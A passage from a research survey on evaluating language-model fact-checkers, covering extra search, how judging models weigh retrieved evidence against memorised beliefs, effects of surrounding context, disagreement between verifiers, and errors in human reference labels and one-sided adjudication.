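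In the full-source test, overall accuracy barely changed, because 10 verdicts went from right to wrong and 11 from wrong to right. It is unclear why these verdicts changed. The server may have reused stored results from earlier requests, but the researchers did not test this directly, and two runs on another 714 claims gave identical replies to every claim.

The order of the passages may also matter. When the researchers removed the ranking step in the small-source test on AVeriTeC, the model received the same passages for 99 of 100 claims, but in a different order for 31. Accuracy fell from 65% to 61%, though some of the drop may be variation between runs.

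The researchers then repeated the full-source comparison with a setup that kept one copy of the model loaded, which reduced the unexplained changes. The simplest method, searching again if needed, now corrected seven verdicts and made one correct verdict wrong. It gained one to four points, depending on the set, but took more than twice as many model calls. The agent still had no clear advantage. On 714 further Wikipedia claims, it scored 54.2%, compared with 55.7% for the single search, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from −5.2 to +2.1 points. The agent is therefore unlikely to help much on claims of this kind, but the researchers did not repeat the test on further claims from AVeriTeC, where it had looked most promising.

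These results have other limits. A 9-billion-parameter model may plan searches badly, and a stronger model could make better use of the same tools. The researchers had already used all 293 claims while developing their system, which could have affected the comparison in either direction. With about 100 claims in each set, their test could not detect a net change smaller than roughly 8 to 12 verdicts. The searches also covered fixed collections, not the live web.

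### Extra search with other models

Evidence from other models is mixed, and much of it concerns slightly different tasks. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) tested a verifier that could request a second search when it was unsure. Accuracy rose from 38.1% to 47.6% on 63 AVeriTeC claims (six more correct verdicts) and fell from 60.0% to 56.4% on 55 ClimateCheck claims (two fewer). The second round also supplied up to eight passages, compared with three in the single search, so the gain on AVeriTeC may come from the extra passages. With either method, the model was much less accurate than when it was given the annotators' own evidence.

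*FineVerify* (2026) found a much clearer benefit when GPT-5-mini made several separate attempts at answering difficult questions through web search and then checked the results in detail. With four attempts, average accuracy on four sets of questions rose from 59.2% to 67.4%. With twelve, GPT-5-mini overtook the larger GPT-5 on one of the sets. This shows that a stronger model can use extra searching and checking to improve its answers. But later searches have less to add when checking a claim, because the claim already contains the name or date to look for, and the first search is therefore more likely to succeed than it is for a question.

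Earlier work suggests that more searching helps only up to a point, even for answering questions. Pavlíček and colleagues cite a study of search agents in which accuracy rose up to about three searches and then levelled off. They also cite the FIRE paper, in which forcing the verifier to search more raised the cost without improving its verdicts.

A larger study of political claims compares fact-checking with and without web search. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested how well 15 models reproduced the ratings of PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation. The score is the average F1 across PolitiFact's six ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 and GPT-4o mini's by 0.35. The Gemini 2.0 models did worse with search, apparently because they hardly used it.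 Gemini 2.0 Flash cited a web page in only 14 of more than 6,000 answers.

When DeVerna and colleagues gave the two GPT search models summaries of PolitiFact's articles from a database, the models' scores rose by a further 0.16 and 0.24. They conclude that the main obstacle is access to the right information, not the models' ability to reason about it. However, as in other tests on claims that fact-checkers have already investigated, the models could often copy a published verdict. Each summary included PolitiFact's rating, and GPT-4o with search linked to PolitiFact's article on the claim in 46% of its answers.

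## How the judging model reads the evidence

Even when the evidence packet contains the right passage, the verdict depends on the model that reads it. A judging model can rely on what it learned in training instead of the packet. Its verdicts also change with the length of the packet and the text shown around the claim. Two models can disagree widely about the same evidence.

### Beliefs that the evidence doesn't change

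A judging model's learned associations can outweigh the retrieved evidence, as happened with the claim that Samuel Oboh is Nigerian. Min and colleagues tested this claim on three versions of a verifier built on LLaMA. One was given only the claim, another compared it with other biographies of Oboh generated by the model under test, and the third was given the retrieved Wikipedia passages. All three labeled the claim as supported, although Wikipedia describes Oboh as a Canadian architect. He could also be Nigerian, but that description doesn't support the claim, so the correct verdict was "not supported".

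The likelihood check, which relies on Wikipedia's wording rather than a model's judgment, caught the mistake. Adding the check to the largest LLaMA model, which was not trained to follow instructions, raised its F1 on InstructGPT's biographies from 54.6% to 80.1%. The check slightly lowered ChatGPT's F1 on biographies from all three systems. Min and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT is less affected than LLaMA by what it learned in training and by distracting passages.

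*Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (Sun, Shang and colleagues, 2026) measures how often evidence changes a model's verdict. Seven models judged claims from political, numerical and general fact-checks, several times each, without evidence. A model counted as confident about a claim if it gave the same verdict every time.

Models that had been wrong then received accurate evidence, and models that had been right received false evidence that GPT-4o had written by altering the real text. The table covers the confident verdicts.

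| Model | Wrong verdicts corrected by accurate evidence | Right verdicts kept despite false evidence |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40.8% | 71.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.7% | 56.3% |
| Phi-4 | 42.8% | 49.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 29.8% | 50.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 26.4% | 71.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 24.7% | 40.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 30.8% | 30.0% |

Sun and colleagues treat a high figure in the last column as good because they want to know whether the claim is true. A high figure is a fault in a verifier meant to report what its source supports, because that verifier should reject a claim the packet contradicts, regardless of how the model would judge the claim without the packet.

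The results in the middle column are poor under either definition. Even the best model kept its wrong verdict on more than half of the claims it had been confidently wrong about, despite seeing accurate evidence. Mistral-7B's figure comes from very few cases, since it was confidently wrong on less than 1% of the claims. When DeepSeek-V3 had been wrong but inconsistent, accurate evidence corrected 67% of its verdicts, so confidence seems to make a large difference. The models also accepted news of events after their training more readily than they corrected confident mistakes.

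Oddly, Llama 3 8B gave up 70% of its correct verdicts but only 31% of its wrong ones. One possible reason is that GPT-4o's false evidence contradicted the model's verdict more directly than the real evidence did. The claims on which a model is confidently wrong are also likely to be harder than average, and some may have the wrong label.

### When retrieved evidence lowers accuracy

Evidence can also make a model less accurate than it was with no evidence. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on claims from AVeriTeC and from ClimateCheck, a set of climate claims from social media. The model received the claim alone, with three retrieved passages, or with the evidence annotators had recorded.

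| Evidence | AVeriTeC (63 claims) | ClimateCheck (55 claims) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 69.1% |
| Retrieved passages | 38.1% | 60.0% |
| Annotators' evidence | 87.3% | 70.9% |

Opus gave 27 fewer correct verdicts on AVeriTeC and five fewer on ClimateCheck when it was given retrieved passages. With the annotators' evidence, it gave only four more correct verdicts on AVeriTeC and one more on ClimateCheck than with no evidence. The researchers say that label errors could explain gaps below about five percentage points, which would include the gain on ClimateCheck.

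The large fall on AVeriTeC may reflect abstentions by Opus rather than passages that misled it. Under the study's prompts, the model should answer "not enough" when the evidence can't settle the claim. A model that followed this instruction would give that answer if it received three irrelevant passages, and the test would usually count it as wrong. With no passages, the same model could answer from memory and be right. The study doesn't break down Opus's verdicts by label, so it is unclear how much of the fall came from such abstentions.

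Retrieved evidence had mixed effects on two smaller models, Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters. It raised their accuracy on AVeriTeC by 21.6 and 6.8 points respectively, and made almost no difference on SciFact, a set of biomedical claims. On ClimateCheck, it lowered the 8-billion model's accuracy from 52.6% to 28.2% and the 70-billion model's from 53.9% to 34.5%.

ClimateCheck is difficult because the claims are informal posts and the evidence consists of 394,269 scientific abstracts. On average, a claim and its correct evidence share less than 5% of their words. In one case, the search returned a paper on sea-surface temperature for a post with a hashtag about disappearing ice caps.

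Replacing the retrieved evidence with the annotators' evidence raised the Llama models' accuracy by 14 to 22 points, depending on the model and the set. The researchers conclude that retrieval is the main bottleneck. That fits AVeriTeC better than ClimateCheck, where the gains of 14 and 15 points would bring the two Llama models to only about 42% and 50%, still below their scores with no evidence. If a model does worse with the right abstract than with none, better retrieval won't be enough. The model also has to recognise that a slangy post and a formal abstract are about the same finding.

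The scores without evidence also call for some caution, because a claim's wording can give away its label. A simple statistical program that had learned only which words go with which labels scored 60.2% on ClimateCheck, higher than both Llama models. Some correct answers in a claim-only test may therefore come from the claim's tone rather than from knowledge of the subject.

A model's general expectations can also make it less accurate. On ClimateFEVER, another set of climate claims, Llama 70B marked more than 85% of the claims as refuted, while the annotators had refuted fewer than 20%. Its accuracy without evidence was 24%, about the same as random guessing. Retrieved Wikipedia passages raised its accuracy to 44%.

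### Whether a verdict from memory is still a check

Opus can judge 81% of AVeriTeC claims correctly from memory, which raises the question of why a verifier should search at all. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) likewise finds that models can settle many claims without evidence. In *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026), a small model called Phi-4-mini averaged 69.1 from memory and 76.5 with retrieval over nine sets of claims, on a scale where 100 means separating true from false claims perfectly. GPT-4.1 scored 84.0 without retrieval, and it beat Phi-4-mini with retrieval on every set except the multilingual one. Answering from memory is also faster and cheaper than searching.

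A judging model may have the same false beliefs as the model it is checking. Min and colleagues had ChatGPT judge biographies, including some it had written, without giving it any evidence.

| Biographies by | Human score | ChatGPT from memory | ChatGPT with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 42.5% | 82.1% | 47.6% |
| ChatGPT | 58.3% | 90.1% | 65.1% |
| PerplexityAI | 71.5% | 74.8% | 72.3% |

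When ChatGPT judged claims from memory, it gave its own biographies the highest score and ranked PerplexityAI, the most accurate system, last. Random verdicts would have been better at finding the unsupported claims in all three sets of biographies. A model writes a false detail because it rates that detail as likely, so it will probably rate it as likely again when judging. Relying on memory did less damage to the verdicts on PerplexityAI's biographies, possibly because PerplexityAI took much of its text from search results.

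Current models have memorised far more facts than ChatGPT had in 2023 and would make fewer such mistakes. But the mistakes left in a strong model's answers are the ones it couldn't detect, and a judge trained on similar text will tend to miss them too. Memorised facts are also least useful for checking claims about obscure people and recent events.

Giving the model evidence doesn't guarantee that it uses the evidence. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, test this by taking the evidence away:

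1. The verifier reads a set of sentences, gives a verdict and cites the sentences that justify it.
2. The researchers delete the cited sentences and ask for a new verdict.
3. They repeat this for a fixed number of rounds, deleting whatever the verifier cites each time.

A verifier that relies on its evidence should switch to "not enough information" when that evidence is removed, but the models Deng and colleagues tested often didn't. In their example, one sentence supports the claim that Queen is a British rock band formed in London. When that sentence is deleted, the model can keep its "supported" verdict and cite an unrelated sentence instead. Across many claims, the share of unchanged verdicts fell at first and then levelled off well above zero.

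A verdict can stay unchanged for reasons other than memory. A second sentence may also support the claim, or the verifier may have cited the wrong sentence in the first round and left the right one in place. Repeating the deletion makes these explanations less likely but doesn't rule them out. Deng and colleagues also trained models on each claim twice, once with its evidence and once without, and taught them to abstain when the evidence was missing. On four sets of claims, these models' verdicts depended more on the evidence than those of models with ordinary training.

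Verdicts that a verifier gives from memory can help estimate how many of a model's claims are true, provided that someone has measured the verifier's errors on similar text. They don't show that Wikipedia supports a claim, even when they are right, because the verifier hasn't checked that. Naming a source makes the problem worse, because readers will assume that the verdict came from it. Running the verifier again without the evidence would show which verdicts the evidence could have changed.

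### The same evidence in different forms

Small changes in prompting can also affect a verifier's accuracy. Min and colleagues had a model turn each claim into a question, answer it from the passages and compare the answer with the claim. For the correct claim that Samuel Oboh is an architect, the model generated a question about his job and answered "Vice President". That was also true, but it didn't match "architect", so the verifier rejected the claim. Asking the model "True or False?" instead worked much better, raising the average F1 over both labels from 47.3% to 69.2% on biographies generated by PerplexityAI.

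In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) varied the evidence but always included the passage that decides the claim. Their test, JSFactCheckBench, uses 85 questions about misleading information that had spread on Japanese social media, such as whether calling an ambulance in Japan is free. Eleven language models wrote a total of two answers per question, and one of them, Llama 3 8B, also split the answers into 1,913 claims.

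The researchers decided in advance which websites could count as evidence. Their list has 1,397 domains from four groups:

- domains that Japan's registry gives only to verified bodies, such as government offices, universities and companies
- the sites of 73 newspapers, broadcasters and other media organisations
- the sites of 1,029 companies on the Tokyo Stock Exchange
- 322 domains that Japanese Wikipedia cites at least twice in articles on politics, incidents, disasters and elections

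The list of approved sites leaves out blogs and two fact-checking sites, which might have published a verdict on the same claim. The list controls quality only by site, so a poor page on an approved site still counts as evidence.

For each claim, the researchers ran a Google search and kept up to ten pages from approved domains. Three professional annotators read the same pages and recorded the passage that settled the claim. Each label has a reference date, usually the day the researchers collected the evidence, because the answers to 46% of the questions can change over time.

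Six models then judged the 1,738 claims that it was possible to verify. Four were open models for Japanese with 8 to 12 billion parameters, and the other two were OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. They saw the evidence in one of three forms:

- **Passage:** only the text that the annotators had quoted
- **Page:** up to 6,000 characters of the page around that text
- **Ten pages:** up to 600 characters from each of the pages the annotators had seen, including the quoted text

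The scores below are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "supported", "refuted" and "not enough information". Random answers would score 0.313.

| Model | No evidence | Passage | Page | Up to ten pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Swallow | 0.444 | 0.691 | 0.569 | 0.458 |
| Qwen3-Swallow | 0.463 | 0.695 | 0.670 | 0.622 |
| LLM-jp-4 | 0.485 | 0.752 | 0.670 | 0.624 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Ja | 0.490 | 0.724 | 0.629 | 0.581 |
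| GPT-5.1 | 0.549 | 0.770 | 0.701 | 0.700 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.600 | 0.753 | 0.718 | 0.705 |

The best and worst models are 0.08 apart when given only the passage, 0.15 apart with a whole page, and 0.25 apart with ten pages. Testing on the passage alone would make the models look almost equally good.

The length of the packet can't explain the last drop, because ten extracts of 600 characters contain no more text than one extract of 6,000. The open models seem to have trouble choosing between sources. Llama-3.1-Swallow did barely better with ten pages than with no evidence, even though the pages included the deciding passage. The scores of GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 5 barely fell at this step. Many verifiers, including VeriScore, give their judging model a similar packet of extracts.

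Even in the easiest condition, with the whole page to read, the six models were right on 65% to 75% of all claims. Errors in the labels probably explain only part of this shortfall. Two more annotators relabelled 50 claims using only the quoted passage, and both agreed with the original label on 94% of them.

Telling the models the reference date made little difference. It changed the scores by 0.063 at most, and the effect was statistically significant for only three of the six models.

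Adding the original question and the full answer had a much larger effect. A verifier might include them so that the judging model can work out who a pronoun such as "he" refers to. The prompt included instructions to use this text only for that purpose and to judge the claim alone. Even so, with the quoted passage as evidence, the four open models' scores fell from 0.67–0.75 to 0.33–0.37. GPT-5.1's score fell from 0.776 to 0.714, and Sonnet 5's hardly changed.

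LLM-jp-4 marked 54% of the claims as supported when it was given only the claim, the date and the passage, close to the annotators' 53%. When it was also given the question and answer, it marked 93% as supported. With that added context, a developer using this verifier to measure factual precision would have got a score 40 points too high.

Niwa and colleagues think the open models treat the surrounding answer as evidence for the claim. The longer prompt alone is unlikely to be the cause, because the same models performed much better with ten pages of evidence. SAFE avoids the problem by rewriting each claim, so the judge doesn't see a fluent text that agrees with every claim. The rewriting can introduce mistakes, however.

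Annotators also marked how important each claim was to the question. About a quarter of the claims answered it directly, and most of the others gave related information. With the whole page as evidence, all six models were 3.6 to 12.4 points less accurate on the direct answers, and the difference was statistically significant for three of them. Sonnet 5 had the highest overall accuracy, at 74.6%, but on direct answers it scored 67.0%, below GPT-5.1's 70.7%.

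The mix of labels was nearly the same in both groups, so it doesn't explain the difference. The questions came from misleading posts, and direct answers may be harder to judge because they concern the point the posts got wrong. A formula that counts every claim equally hides the difference. One answer in the test stated that calling an ambulance in Japan normally costs money and that the number to call is 119. A wrong verdict on either claim would matter a great deal to someone who needs an ambulance, but only the first claim answers the question about cost.

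With only 85 questions, all in Japanese, small differences between models are not reliable. The open models' performance dropped far too much for chance to explain, though the drop may be specific to models of this size.

### Two verifiers on the same claims

The ten models that Pavlíček and colleagues ran on identical packets differed greatly in how often they abstained. A similar disagreement can change a study's headline result. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan, 2026) checked whether Reddit comments supported 2,000 claims taken from Reddit Answers, a search feature that summarises the site's posts and comments.

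The verifier compared each claim first with the comments that the answer quoted, then with other comments it listed as sources, and then with the eight most similar unused comments from the same discussions. It counted a claim as unsupported only if none of these comparisons found support.

The researchers used two models to judge whether the claims were supported. MiniCheck, a 7-billion-parameter model built for this task, labeled 28.8% of the claims unsupported. GPT-4o-mini, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, labeled 11.0% unsupported.

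| | GPT-4o-mini: unsupported | GPT-4o-mini: supported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck: unsupported | 174 | 402 | 576 |
| MiniCheck: supported | 46 | 1,378 | 1,424 |
| Total | 220 | 1,780 | 2,000 |

Both models rejected 8.7% of the claims, and at least one rejected 31.1%. The true rate of unsupported claims could fall outside this range, because both models could wrongly reject a claim whose support is spread over several comments, or wrongly accept one that merely resembles a comment. Goyal and colleagues say their measurements can't identify the true rate, and they treat the 8.7% as tentative evidence that some claims have no traceable source.

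The two verifiers in the table disagreed on 448 claims. If every claim is either supported or not, one of them was wrong each time, so together they made at least 448 mistakes. Even without human labels, we can therefore conclude that at least one verifier was wrong on at least 224 claims (11.2%).

In 402 of the 448 disagreements, MiniCheck rejected a claim that GPT-4o-mini accepted. MiniCheck may be too strict with paraphrases, or GPT-4o-mini may be too lenient. Much of Reddit Answers' text is general advice, and GPT-4o-mini might accept advice that matches its training data even when no comment contains it.

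The two rejected 174 of the same claims. They would have shared only about 63 if their rejections had been independent, so they respond to some of the same features of the claims. Their agreement was moderate on the quoted comments (kappa of 0.42) but hardly better than chance on the comments that the answer hadn't used (kappa of 0.09).

MiniCheck's published accuracy isn't enough to tell which figure is closer to the truth. On a standard test, the average of its sensitivity and specificity was 77.4%. If both are 77.4% on the Reddit claims, the Rogan–Gladen correction turns the 28.8% into about 11%, which happens to match GPT-4o-mini's figure. If MiniCheck accepts 85% of supported claims and rejects 69.8% of unsupported ones, the average is the same but the corrected rate is about 25%. Giving each claim three chances would change both values again.

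Comparisons between topics may be more reliable than the overall rate. Both models found the highest share of unsupported claims in answers about finance (37.5% for MiniCheck and 13.5% for GPT-4o-mini), which Goyal and colleagues take as a sign of this. But with only four topics, two verifiers would agree on the worst one a quarter of the time by chance. The gap between finance and the other topics is clear for MiniCheck but borderline for GPT-4o-mini, and both models might find financial claims harder to match with comments.

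The overlap is most useful for deciding which claims people should check. The 174 claims that both models rejected are a sensible place to look for real errors. To estimate the true rate, annotators would need to label a random sample from each of the four groups and weight the results by group size. The 1,378 claims that both models accepted matter most for this estimate. If 5% were unsupported, that would add 69 claims that both verifiers missed.

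## How often the human labels are wrong

Researchers usually measure a verifier's accuracy by comparing its verdicts with reference labels, which are human verdicts they treat as correct. If a label is wrong, a correct verdict can count as an error, and a verdict that repeats the annotator's mistake can count as correct.

### How people labelled the FActScore biographies

Min and colleagues hired freelancers through Upwork for $15 to $25 an hour. For labeling claims, they chose those who listed fact-checking as their expertise and passed a two-hour test. Each task covered three biographies of the same person, one from each system. The annotator marked every claim as supported, not supported or irrelevant, using English Wikipedia as the standard.

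Only one annotator labeled the claims in 90% of the tasks. Two people labeled the other 10%, and they agreed on 96% of claims from InstructGPT, 90% from ChatGPT and 88% from PerplexityAI. Some of this agreement would happen by chance, especially for PerplexityAI, where most claims are supported. Correcting for chance gives kappas of about 0.93, 0.82 and 0.73, if the figures cover all three labels and the two annotators used each label at the same rate as each other. The labels are least certain for PerplexityAI, which also made the fewest errors. Annotators marked about 12% of its claims as not supported and disagreed with each other on about 12%.

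Min and colleagues sorted the disagreements by cause:

| Cause of the disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different interpretations of the fact | 21% |
| Subjective claim | 21% |
| Plain mistake by an annotator | 21% |
| Wikipedia implies the claim but doesn't state it | 16% |
| How strictly to judge the claim | 11% |
| Wikipedia contradicts itself | 5% |
| Confusion between two people or things | 5% |

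The first, second, fourth and fifth rows make up about 70% of the disagreements, where careful annotators could reasonably differ. For example, Wikipedia's article on Gerhard Fischer is titled "Gerhard Fischer (inventor)" because of his metal detector, but its text says that Alexander Graham Bell had invented one decades earlier. In another case, a biography called a building the first in Edmonton to be certified under LEED, a rating system for environmentally friendly construction. Wikipedia says only that it was the first project in the city to reach LEED Gold, one of the system's levels.

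Plain mistakes were much rarer. The two annotators disagreed on about 9% of claims, and a fifth of those disagreements, or nearly 2% of all claims, came from a mistake. Since one of the two was right each time, a single annotator made such a mistake on about 1% of claims. But this excludes mistakes that both annotators made. The examples about Jack Leach's batting and Zamfir Arbore's newspaper job both involve facts that aren't on the person's own page, and a second annotator could easily miss them too.

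A separate check gives a similar figure. Min and colleagues examined 30 unsupported PerplexityAI claims and found that three had the wrong label. That is 10% of the unsupported claims but only about 1% of all PerplexityAI's claims, so it hardly affects the average score. It matters more for F1, because even a perfect verifier would appear to miss a tenth of PerplexityAI's unsupported claims. With only 30 claims checked, the true share of unsupported claims with wrong labels could be anywhere from 2% to 27%.

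More careful labelling is expensive. The FActScore labels cost $4 per biography, or roughly 12 cents per claim, while Niwa and colleagues paid about $7.50 per claim for their Japanese test. In that test, one annotator's verdict of "supported" or "refuted" overruled two of "not enough information". This rule makes sense when annotators mostly err by overlooking evidence, because the one who found some had to quote it, but it also lets one person's misreading decide the label. The later recheck of 50 claims would probably have exposed misreadings, but it used only the quoted passages, so it was a weak test of whether the annotators had missed better evidence.

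### Mislabelled and ambiguous examples in other test sets

In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) looked for bad labels in 14 public benchmarks, the standard sets of examples researchers use to test their systems. They drew 1,749 examples, each with a document and a statement that the document may or may not support. The model that judges the statement is given the document, so it doesn't have to search for it.

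Reading every example would have taken too long, so they used language models to select the suspicious ones:

1. Four models judged every example. The researchers kept the 40% on which at least one model disagreed with the human label.
2. Other model judges checked whether the written reasoning behind those verdicts was complete, coherent and faithful. This left 344 examples.
3. Two of the researchers read each example along with the model's reasoning. They decided whether the label was wrong, the model was wrong or the example was debatable.

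They found that 117 examples were mislabelled (6.7% of the 1,749) and 159 were ambiguous (9.1%). The model was wrong on the other 68. In one ambiguous case, the answer depended on knowing that "United" and "the Red Devils" can both mean the football club Manchester United. The model treated the two names as equivalent, but an annotator who didn't know the nickname could reasonably have rejected the statement.

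The published totals imply that at least 69 of the 117 corrections changed a label from "not supported" to "supported". In most of the corrected cases, then, the original annotators had missed supporting evidence, as with Leach and Arbore.

Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous examples changed the ranking of the nine models that Seo and colleagues compared. MiniCheck, the small specialised model that appeared in the Reddit study, fell from second place to fifth. Its macro-F1 rose from 73.4 to 81.2, but the score of OpenAI's o1 rose more, from 72.7 to 85.4. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came first both times.

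Some of MiniCheck's fall may come from how the researchers selected the examples. On the 159 ambiguous ones, o1 scored 9.4 and MiniCheck 30.9, while guessing would score around 50. Ambiguity alone can't explain scores so far below chance. These examples were selected because a large general model had contradicted the label, and similar models will usually contradict it too, so removing them helps o1 more than MiniCheck. To avoid such bias, Seo and colleagues left the four models used for the selection out of the ranking, but one of the four was o3-mini, which is closely related to o1.

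It is also unclear how far the error rates apply elsewhere. Nobody inspected the other 1,405 examples, so the true number of bad labels could be higher. It could also be lower, because the two researchers who read an example initially agreed only 52.4% of the time and had a model's argument against the label in front of them. Before the study began, a filter had removed about 42% of the original examples because a model judged their statements too vague to verify. Seo and colleagues warn against applying the combined figure of 16% to the full benchmarks.

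### Specialists who miss planted errors

Labelling is much harder when the text is a "deep research" report, a long survey that an AI system writes after searching the literature. Checking a single claim in one can take hours. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested how well specialists label these reports. They recruited PhD students who had published in fields such as control theory, public health and environmental engineering. Each student wrote research questions in their own field, had AI systems answer them, and chose three of the reports to check. The students judged whole sentences instead of atomic claims, and a sentence counted as unsupported if any part lacked support.

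The sentences included 143 hidden tests with known answers. For 120 of them, the researchers added an error to a real sentence. One original sentence said that persistence was one of the factors associated with language learners' listening scores, and the altered version called it the main factor. Another alteration swapped the findings of two papers. The other 23 were genuine sentences that the researchers had checked against their citations. The specialists knew about the hidden tests and knew that their full pay depended on passing them.

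Working alone, the specialists judged 60.8% of the hidden tests correctly. They then went through three rounds of what Huang and colleagues call auditing. In each round, an AI agent checked the same sentences and gave its verdict and reasons where it disagreed with the current label. The specialist then decided whether to change the label. Accuracy on the hidden tests rose to 80.4% after the first round, about 86% after the second and 90.9% after the third, as the agents became stronger.

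The published percentages can be turned back into counts for the first round:

| Before auditing | Sentences | Correct label after auditing |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist and agent both right | 64 | 64 |
| Only the agent right | 40 | 32 |
| Only the specialist right | 23 | 19 |
| Both wrong | 16 | 0 |

The specialists began with 87 correct answers and the agent had 104, but together they reached 115. The specialists accepted most of the good corrections and rejected most of the bad ones, so they were better at judging an argument than at finding the evidence. No group rechecked the sentences without the agent, so some of the improvement over the three rounds could come from the extra time.

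The specialists scored only 60.8% mainly because they failed to notice errors. Of the 143 hidden tests, 120 contained a planted error, so someone who rejected every sentence without reading it would have scored 84%. The specialists' score therefore doesn't mean that they get four in ten ordinary claims wrong.

Only 27% of the ordinary sentences in the benchmark are unsupported, according to the final labels. If the specialists accepted all 23 genuine sentences in the hidden tests, they must have caught 64 of the 120 planted errors, or 53%. At those rates, they would label about 87% of ordinary sentences correctly. If they accepted only 18 of the 23, they would label about 73% correctly. Planted errors may also be easier or harder to notice than natural ones.

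Even 87% would be a serious problem for anyone testing a verifier. All the wrong labels would then be "supported" labels on unsupported sentences, and the specialists would have missed nearly half of the errors. A verifier that caught the errors they missed would be marked wrong for each one.

### SAFE on the specialists' benchmark

Huang and colleagues used the audited labels to compare verifiers on 621 sentences from 15 reports. Their own verifier, DeepFact-Eval, reads the whole report for context, runs several searches, summarises the documents it finds and looks for specific details in each one. They also adapted GPT-Researcher, a general research agent, to check claims. All the verifiers in the table used GPT-4.1.

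| Verifier | Accuracy | Share of acceptances that were right | Share of supported sentences accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 52.5% | 71.9% | 37.0% |
| SAFE | 55.9% | 76.3% | 40.6% |
| FIRE | 58.5% | 69.2% | 58.3% |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 66.7% | 98.9% |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 85.7% | 88.2% |

These figures imply that about 61% of the sentences were labeled "supported". A program that accepted every sentence would therefore have scored higher than SAFE, VeriScore and FIRE. SAFE's main problem was that it rejected 59% of the supported sentences. Huang and colleagues attribute this to its reliance on snippets, because the support for a technical sentence is often spread across a document.

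The scoring of SAFE also contributes. SAFE judges atomic claims, so a sentence counted as unsupported if SAFE rejected any claim in it. If each sentence contains four claims and mistakes are independent, rejecting 20% of supported claims means rejecting 59% of supported sentences. The 55.9% is therefore not comparable with the 84.5% agreement that Zhao and colleagues found for SAFE on single biography claims. It reflects SAFE's performance on specialist reports more than the accuracy of its verdicts on simple facts.

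DeepFact-Eval also had an advantage over the other verifiers because it was used to propose changes to the labels. The GPT-4.1 version in the table did this in the second round of auditing, and a GPT-5 version did it in the third. SAFE and VeriScore were not used this way. The US Food and Drug Administration's 2007 guidance on diagnostic tests warns of a similar problem, where a new test tends to look too good if the standard for judging it depends partly on its own results.

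In the first round of auditing, the specialists accepted the agent's proposals to replace a correct label with a wrong one on four of the hidden tests. But such errors probably can't explain DeepFact-Eval's whole lead over SAFE. After the last round, about 9% of the labels on the hidden tests were still wrong. If the same share of all 621 labels were wrong, and every wrong label matched DeepFact-Eval's verdict and contradicted SAFE's, correcting them would lower DeepFact-Eval to about 74% and raise SAFE to 65%, leaving a gap of 9 points.

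Huang and colleagues also report that no other verifier did better than DeepFact-Eval on the hidden tests, whose correct answers did not depend on any agent. They acknowledge that repeated revisions could fit the benchmark to the agents' tendencies, so they plan to have specialists recheck the benchmark whenever revisions have changed more than 5% of the verdicts.

DeepFact-Eval costs $1.16 per sentence, which limits its use, though a version that checks ten related sentences together costs 21 cents and still reaches 76.3%.

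### Rechecking only the disagreements

When a verifier contradicts a human label, researchers often have someone look again and decide which was right. Rechecking only these cases is called one-sided adjudication. It shows which of the two is more accurate, but not how accurate either one is, because the cases where they agree go unchecked. Skipping those cases seems efficient because they look settled.

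Let *d* be the share of claims on which the verifier and the human label disagree. In those disputes, the verifier is right in a share *w* and the human in a share *v*. Let *a* be the share of agreed verdicts that are right. Then:

verifier accuracy = (1 − *d*)*a* + *dw*

human accuracy = (1 − *d*)*a* + *dv*

accuracy gap = *d*(*w* − *v*)

Rechecking the disputes is enough to calculate the gap between the two accuracies, because the unknown *a* cancels out. Calculating either accuracy on its own still requires *a*. When there are only two possible labels, one side must be right in every dispute, so *v* = 1 − *w*, unless the recheck leaves some cases undecided.

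The hidden tests in the DeepFact study are a rare case where all these quantities are known. In the first round, the specialists and the agent disagreed on 63 of 143 sentences (*d* = 44%). The agent was right on 40 of those (*w* = 63%) and the specialists on 23 (*v* = 37%). Across all 143 sentences, the gap is 12 percentage points in the agent's favour.

Rechecking only those 63 disputes and assuming that the 80 agreed verdicts were right would put the agent's accuracy at 84% and the specialists' at 72%. The true figures were lower, at 73% and 61%, because 16 of the 80 agreed verdicts were wrong, and auditing didn't correct any of them. Rechecking only the disputes would therefore measure the gap between the agent and the specialists correctly but overstate both accuracies by 11 points.

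The human and the verifier are likely to make the same mistake when they use the same evidence. If both read only Zamfir Arbore's own page, both will reject the true claim about his newspaper job, and because they agree, nobody will recheck it.

Medical researchers call this method discrepant resolution. The FDA advises against using it to estimate a test's sensitivity and specificity, and says an unbiased estimate requires rechecking at least some of the agreed cases against a reliable standard. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review of test methods, also describes the method as biased and typically not recommended. Rechecking only the disputed cases therefore can't supply the *s* and *t* needed for the Rogan–Gladen correction. The best-known result for SAFE also comes from this method. SAFE agreed with human annotators on 72% of claims and was judged right in 76%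 of a sample of disputes.

Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, used one-sided adjudication on four sets of 160 examples each. They combined the verdicts of four language models, including GPT-4. When the combined verdict differed from the original label, two of the researchers judged the example without seeing either one, then discussed any disagreements. They found 6% to 21% of the labels were wrong, depending on the set. The table reconstructs the counts from their percentages and applies the formula.

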